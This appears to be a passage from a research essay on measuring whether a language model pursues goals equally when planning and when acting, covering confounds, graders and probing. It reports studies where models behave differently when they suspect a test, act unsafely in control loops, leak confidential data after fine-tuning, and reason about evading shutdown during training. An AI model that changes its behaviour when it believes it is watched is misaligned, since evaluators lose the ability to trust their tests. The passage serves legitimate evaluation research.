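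Asking a model for a plan can affect what it plans, even when planning and acting are tested in separate sessions. Writing out steps for someone else may make the model consider checks that it would skip when acting. Adding a condition in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out would show how much planning changes its actions.

### Suspected tests and unreal stakes

Models sometimes suspect that a task is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They may also believe that the tools or people in the task are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model may behave better than usual if it suspects an alignment test, but worse if it thinks nothing is real. For a harmless goal such as stacking blocks, either belief could increase or reduce effort.

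Either interface can seem more artificial to the model than the other. In Alt's study, the written reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of runs with a single answer and 6% of runs in a control loop. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 37 open-weight models in which their ability to detect tests depended largely on the format of the benchmark, so a text-only question that looks like an exam may be easier to recognize as a test. Acting can expose clues that a planner would never see. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that decided their environment was simulated, mostly because the clock moved forward with each tool call.

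Simulated tools can be a serious problem with the newest models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. An acting score for GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment would be weak evidence of how it behaves with real tools.

It is less clear how suspecting a test affects behaviour. In Alt's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Even if suspicion caused this whole difference, and the model had suspected a test in every chat run and no simulator run, this would explain only about 15 points of the rise from 2% to 80%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reviews studies with mixed results. One found that adding or removing statements of awareness had little effect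 on open-weight reasoning models, while another found that awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

Testers usually count a model's suspicions of being tested only when it writes them down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such counts a lower bound. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some test scenarios. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when Järviniemi and colleagues asked afterwards. The question may have suggested the idea, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two. Automatic detectors also produce false alarms. *Propensity Inference* (2026) checked the positive results for models other than Claude and found that all were wrong or ambiguous.

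*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way to study a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it believed it was in a test, so the hints reveal the belief even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. The method works only for a model trained to leave such a sign, so it can't measure awareness in an ordinary product.

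Testers can still make both interfaces more realistic. Alt found that models often suspected a test when a hazard appeared immediately, so he put one or two ordinary tasks before it. Real tools in a sealed environment are better than invented tool results. Testers should also report how often the model voices suspicion in each interface, and check whether the gap in goal-directedness is similar with and without those runs. Just leaving those runs out is a poor fix, because they may differ in other ways too.

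### Trained habits that compete with the goal

Trained habits of brevity, speed and caution can affect one interface more than the other. In a measuring task, a habit of finishing quickly would reduce the number of readings a model takes but not the number it plans, so the gap would be negative. In software repair, a habit of brevity could lead a model to leave tests out of its written plan but still run them when acting, so the gap would be positive. No experiment has tested these predictions.

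Caution and compliance seem to depend on the interface. When Alt's tasks offered a safe way to follow the instruction, models used it in 55% of single-answer runs but only 29% of runs in a control loop. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra became more cautious in the loop, where each declined or stopped to ask in 84% of runs, up from 52%. The open-weight models became less cautious, and Kimi K3's share of unsafe actions rose from 6% to 42%. If a tester scored progress towards carrying out the user's instruction, these changes could lower the gap for the GPT models and raise it for Kimi.

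Tool use is just as uneven. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 1,526 of 4,000 arithmetic questions that it could reliably answer alone. On factual questions it more often made the opposite mistake, answering without a search when it needed one.

Telling the model in both interfaces that it can take as much time and space as it needs should weaken these habits, and counting words, readings and tool calls will show where they remain. A gap caused by these habits is still a real difference in how the checkpoint pursues the stated goal. But the gap doesn't by itself show that the model values the goal less in one interface, because the model may have learned different habits for writing and for acting.

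### Different graders for plans and outcomes

When plans are graded by reading them and actions by their results, grading errors affect only the planning rate. Suppose the true success rate is 30% in both interfaces. An exact test measures the acting rate correctly, but a judge who reads the plans rejects 5% of the good ones and accepts 10% of the bad ones. The measured planning rate is then 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 35.5%, so planning looks 5.5 points better than acting. If the true rate is 80% in both, the same judge produces a planning rate of 78%, and planning looks 2 points worse. The direction of the error therefore depends on how hard the tasks are.

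Alt's study shows how hard it is to check such a judge. A language model graded the single answers and plans, while software read the control loop's result from the simulator. Alt graded 50 of the judged answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 48, but the judge had called only three of the 50 unsafe, and both disagreements were among those three. The judge also scored a plan with several branches by its least safe branch, whereas an acting model takes only one branch. Both problems could make planning look less safe than it was, so the real increase in unsafe actions might be larger than reported. However, some answers relied on objects that weren't in the scene, such as a knife block, and a judge could accept a plan that no robot could carry out.

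Simple rules have similar problems. Cartagena and Teixeira detected refusals by searching for set phrases. A language model used as a check disagreed with the search in 140 cases, and the search was stricter in 135 of them. Their rules for detecting forbidden tool calls wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Lee and colleagues found that automatic checks missed correct maths answers written in unfamiliar markup. This made structured output seem to reduce accuracy more than it did, until they switched to a language model as judge.

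The best control is to have an executor carry out each plan and apply the same outcome test to both interfaces. This avoids the errors a judge would make in scoring the plans, but adds any errors the executor makes in carrying them out. If the tester has to use a judge, people should check a sample of its verdicts from each interface, with enough successes and failures to estimate how often it accepts failures and rejects successes.

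### Directions and controls

| Confound | Likely effect on the mode gap | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from the wrong interface | Up, if acting has the higher ceiling | A separate ceiling for each interface |
| Prompt and tool wording | Either way | Several wordings, each used in both interfaces |
| Output format and tool-calling cost | Down, mainly for weaker models | Free reasoning first, same format in subtasks |
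| Limits on steps, length and effort | Down if they cut acting short, up if the tester drops unfinished runs | Generous limits, all runs kept, one fixed checkpoint |
| Asking for a statement | Towards zero in a shared conversation | Separate sessions or copied transcripts |
| Evaluation awareness | Either way | Realistic tasks, suspicion reported for each interface |
| Trained rival habits | Either way, depending on model and task | Same permission to take time, counts of words and calls |
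| Different graders | Either way, depending on difficulty | One outcome test for both |

No control fully removes evaluation awareness, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Trained habits are part of the checkpoint's weights, so a tester can weaken them with instructions but can't test the same checkpoint without them. Controls also can't remove the effect of asking for a plan, since a planning interface has to ask for one.

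## What each pattern of results would show

An acting score and a planning score for the same checkpoint and goal can both be high, both be low, or differ in either direction. Here, a score is high if it is close to 1 and low if its whole confidence interval lies well below 1. If each interface has its own ceiling, each combination supports a fairly narrow claim about how fully the model uses its abilities. Each combination also has a rival explanation that a further experiment can test.

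### Similar scores in both interfaces

If both scores are high and the mode gap is inside the equivalence margin, the results support the claim that the checkpoint uses its measured abilities about as fully when it plans as when it acts. However, a model that holds back equally in the subtasks and the full task would also score about 1 in both interfaces. To check for this, the tester can tell a model that usually takes five readings per block to take nine in the subtask, then recalculate the ceilings from the smaller errors. If both scores fall, the model was holding back in both interfaces.

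Low scores in both interfaces suggest that the model isn't using its full ability in either, so the interface is probably not the main cause. But the model may not understand how the parts of the task fit together, in which case the ceilings are too high. To check this, the tester can ask the model in a separate session which steps the task needs. If it lists the right steps but still falls short in both interfaces, a lack of understanding is unlikely to be the cause.

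### A high score in only one interface

A checkpoint that scores high when acting and low when planning seems to leave more of its ability unused when it writes a plan. But it may have left out steps such as "run the tests" because it expected the executor to add them. The tester can check this by telling the checkpoint that a program will carry out the plan exactly as written. If the planning score then rises to match the acting score, the checkpoint had misjudged its executor.

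In the reverse pattern, the model can describe how to reach the goal but does less when it has to act. It might plan nine readings per block and take three. One possible explanation is that it can't keep up a long series of commands, and the subtasks were too short to reveal this. To check, the tester can give the model its own plan in a new session and ask it to carry the plan out. If it takes all nine readings, it had the skill, and it fell short earlier because of what it chose to do without the plan in front of it.

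With MEG, a gap in either direction can also come from a single early decision. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if their first actions differ and lead them into different situations. An acting model that starts by editing the wrong file then faces decisions the planner never faces. The tester should therefore check whether the gap remains on decisions both interfaces share.

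### Rankings of several models

If the order of models that Everitt and colleagues found across four tasks also held across interfaces, that would be further evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model. The scores themselves could still differ between interfaces. For example, three models could score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 when acting and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 when planning. A developer could then use the acting test to pick the most goal-directed of the three planners, but would overestimate its planning score by 0.2 if they assumed it matched the acting score.

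The order may also be stable because both interfaces use the measuring task. The tester can instead use measuring in one interface and software repair in the other, then swap them. An order that stays the same after the swap is much better evidence of a property of the models.

If the models rank differently in the acting and planning interfaces, an acting test does not show which model is the most goal-directed planner. But models with close scores can also swap ranks by chance. Suppose two models have true scores of 0.75 and 0.70 in both interfaces. With 40 tasks, a per-task standard deviation of 0.30 and independent errors, one interface will rank them wrongly about 23% of the time, and the two interfaces will disagree about 35% of the time. Running each interface twice would show whether the ranking changes more between interfaces than between repeats.

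### Whether training to act made the difference

Showing that training to act caused any change requires a checkpoint from before that training. Suppose a model scores 0.5 in both interfaces before training with tools, and afterwards scores 0.8 when acting and 0.7 when planning. Planning has gained 0.2, which is two thirds of the 0.3 gain in acting. The later checkpoint alone shows only a mode gap of 0.1, and that gap would be the same if training had raised acting from 0.7 to 0.8 and left planning at 0.7.

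The tester also needs a control, because any further training might raise both scores. If training to act raised the acting score by 0.3 and the planning score by 0.2, but the same amount of training on maths problems without tools raised both by 0.1, training to act would account for 0.2 of the gain in acting and 0.1 of the gain in planning. Only half of its effect on acting would then carry over to planning.

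*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) shows how much controls can matter. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of tool use, then tested whether it leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace. The leak rate rose from 4.6% to 24.9% when the records included harmful actions, and to 24.6% when another model had removed those actions before training. Records that were harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%, and a public tool-use dataset raised it to only 7.3%. Without these comparisons, the harmful actions would have looked like the cause of the increase. Scores on broad safety benchmarks got worse by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, so they didn't distinguish these cases. The exact figures may not carry over to other agents, because the leak test used a single prompt and the training imitated examples instead of using rewards.

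Two checkpoints may also be too few. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think on 76 prompts that invite reasoning about topics such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25.0% of answers before reinforcement learning, 46.1% about 200 steps in, and 11.8% at the end. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show a fall and miss the earlier rise. The height of the peak is uncertain, because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at that step. The training rewarded correct answers to problems such as maths and coding, so the study doesn't show what training with tools would do.

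The closest published experiment to a before-and-after comparison of planning is in *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026). It used pairs of checkpoints, an earlier one that had learned from demonstrations and a later one that had also had reinforcement learning as an agent. One checkpoint gathered information for a travel plan. Just before that checkpoint's final step, a second checkpoint took over with the complete record and had up to four steps to finish and submit the plan. The table shows the share of 180 tasks that each combination solved, for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

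| Gathers information | Finishes the plan | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 6.1% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| Earlier | Later | 14.4% | 24.4% | 29.4% |
| Later | Earlier | 7.8% | 22.2% | 38.9% |
| Later | Later | 33.9% | 48.9% | 58.9% |

Given the same records, the later checkpoint finished plans better than the earlier one. Its lead was 8 to 12 points when the earlier checkpoint had gathered the records and 20 to 27 points when the later one had gathered them. Training to act therefore improved the plans as well as the search. These success rates reflect both skill and effort, so a tester would need a ceiling for every combination. To compare inspected plans, both checkpoints should also start from the same saved inspection, or better reading will look like better planning.

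Ceilings measured before the training can't be reused after it. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a stage of training on general tool use raised scores on two tool benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while scores on tests without tools held steady or rose modestly. A tester who kept the old ceilings would mistake this new skill for greater effort, mostly in the acting interface.

A checkpoint from before the model was trained to act may also be hard to find. *MidTool* (2026) teaches tool use between pretraining and fine-tuning, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) includes tool-use records in pretraining. For a model like that, the tester would have to train two versions from the same early checkpoint, one with the tool records and one without.

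### Goals that nobody prompted

A model could score 1 for building a tall tower in both interfaces and still have a trained tendency to favour its developer's products, which the block task can't reveal. To look for that tendency, the tester needs tasks where the prompt leaves a choice to the model. For the date program, the model might choose between two equally good software libraries, one of them from its developer. The tester could then count how often the model picks that library in a plan and how often it installs it when acting.

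Searching behaviour for unknown goals is less reliable. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG over a whole class of goals for policies that aimed for any square in a wide goal region. The best policy always went to the nearest squares of the region, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares alone, a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set.

### Equal behaviour and shared goals

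Even identical choices in both interfaces would not prove that one internal goal produced them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict about an agent in a changed environment from the agent's behaviour alone. It starts from favourable assumptions: the agent picks whatever its internal model of the world predicts will give the highest average utility, the observer can see the utility, and the agent's predictions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it.

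Their first theorem covers changes that fix a variable at a given value. The observer can rule out a choice if, and only if, another choice would be better under every world model that fits the observed behaviour. The theorem gives a formula for checking this from the data. If the check rules out no choice, some world models that fit the data equally well lead to different choices.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Among the 40% of patients with a certain blood pressure, all recover with treatment A and half with treatment B. The hospital then starts giving everyone a drug that sets blood pressure to that value. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to the treatments at that blood pressure, so treatment A could cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment B from 20% to 80%. One world model that fits the data predicts 80% for A and 20%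 for B, and another predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. The observer can't tell which of the two the AI has learned, so can't predict its choice. If 90% of patients had that blood pressure from the start, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for A and 45% to 55% for B, and the observer could rule out treatment B.

Observing the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. If the agent knows that a variable has changed but nobody knows how, the observer can't rule out any choice. Uncertainty about the goal widens the ranges further. With a known goal, A's advantage over B could be as low as −0.4, which is A's worst case of 0.4 minus B's best case of 0.8. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which matches the measured one in at least 90% of healthy patients, the advantage could be as low as −0.64. With no known link between the two notions, it could be −1, the lowest possible value.

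The same problem arises for the two interfaces. One model might aim for a correct date program and another for a program that passes the visible tests. If the tests catch every error in the 50 repairs, both models will write the same plans and make the same edits. They will differ only on a repair where the tests miss a bug. A single checkpoint could also have the first aim when it plans and the second when it acts, and its scores on the two interfaces would still be equal. Testing both interfaces on repairs with incomplete tests would narrow the possibilities, but not to one.

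### Evidence from inside the model

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model failed because it didn't know something or because it didn't act on what it knew. Okcu and colleagues tried to separate these causes in the 3,194 grid moves by GPT-OSS-20B. They used probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to estimate where the model "believed" it was and whether it had the key. They combined these estimates with the values inferred from its moves.

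Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the model places itself where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and a 30% chance that it places itself where the values are reversed. Moving right then has an expected value of 0.7 and moving up 0.3. If the model moves up, it loses 0.4 compared with the best move given its own belief, a loss Okcu and colleagues call the belief-action gap. Even moving right loses 0.3 on average compared with the best move for the true position, because the model's belief about its position is uncertain.

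The model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better after it had reasoned, with an average belief-action gap of 0.268, compared with 0.467 when it had to move before reasoning. A clearer picture of the grid is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the beliefs became less precise. The probes picked the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. In three example failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway.

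Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not identify the cause of each failure. A probe shows that information is present in the model's activity but doesn't show that the model uses it. The values are estimates fitted separately for each condition, so part of the fall may come from the change in values. When the researchers tried to control the model's moves by adding a "direction" to its internal activity, the model made the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random direction.

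Changing the written reasoning worked much better. When the researchers combined one decision's prompt with the reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 60% to 67% and its original move 13% to 17%. A tester could examine a mode gap the same way, by pasting the planner's reasoning into the acting session. If the model then takes as many readings as the planner called for, the gap probably comes from what the model reasons about in each interface rather than from difficulty with the commands.

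Arghal and colleagues measured how many of the model's errors a wrong internal map could explain. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal in the real grid were optimal in the map that probes decoded from the model's activity. The share was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. A random move would sometimes be optimal in the decoded map too, so wrong beliefs probably cause a smaller share of the errors.

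For the date program, a tester could train a probe to detect whether the model's activity encodes that 1900 was not a leap year. If the probe finds this in both interfaces, but only the plan includes the century exception, ignorance probably doesn't explain the model's mistake when acting. The tester would still need to find out why the model didn't use what it knew.

### Models that only write plans

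The claim that a model which only writes plans is less goal-directed can be read as a claim about one checkpoint in two interfaces. On that reading, a positive mode gap larger than the equivalence margin would support the claim if the gap held across several wordings and executors, remained when the planner knew that the executor would add nothing, and also appeared between blind acting and the inspected plan. A gap inside the margin, or a negative one, would count against the claim.

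If the claim is instead about a model never trained to act, the tester would need to compare the planning scores of two checkpoints that differ only in whether they were trained to act. Higher planning scores after that training, as in the example where they rose from 0.5 to 0.7, would support the claim. Equal planning scores would count against it, even if the trained model scored much higher when acting.

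The scores don't measure how often anyone follows the plan, so its effect on readers is a separate question. To measure it, a tester could randomly give programmers either the model's plan for the date program or no plan, then compare what share of each group tests the year 1900. If a confident plan that omits this test leads fewer programmers to run it, the plan has influenced them, whatever the model's goal-directedness score.
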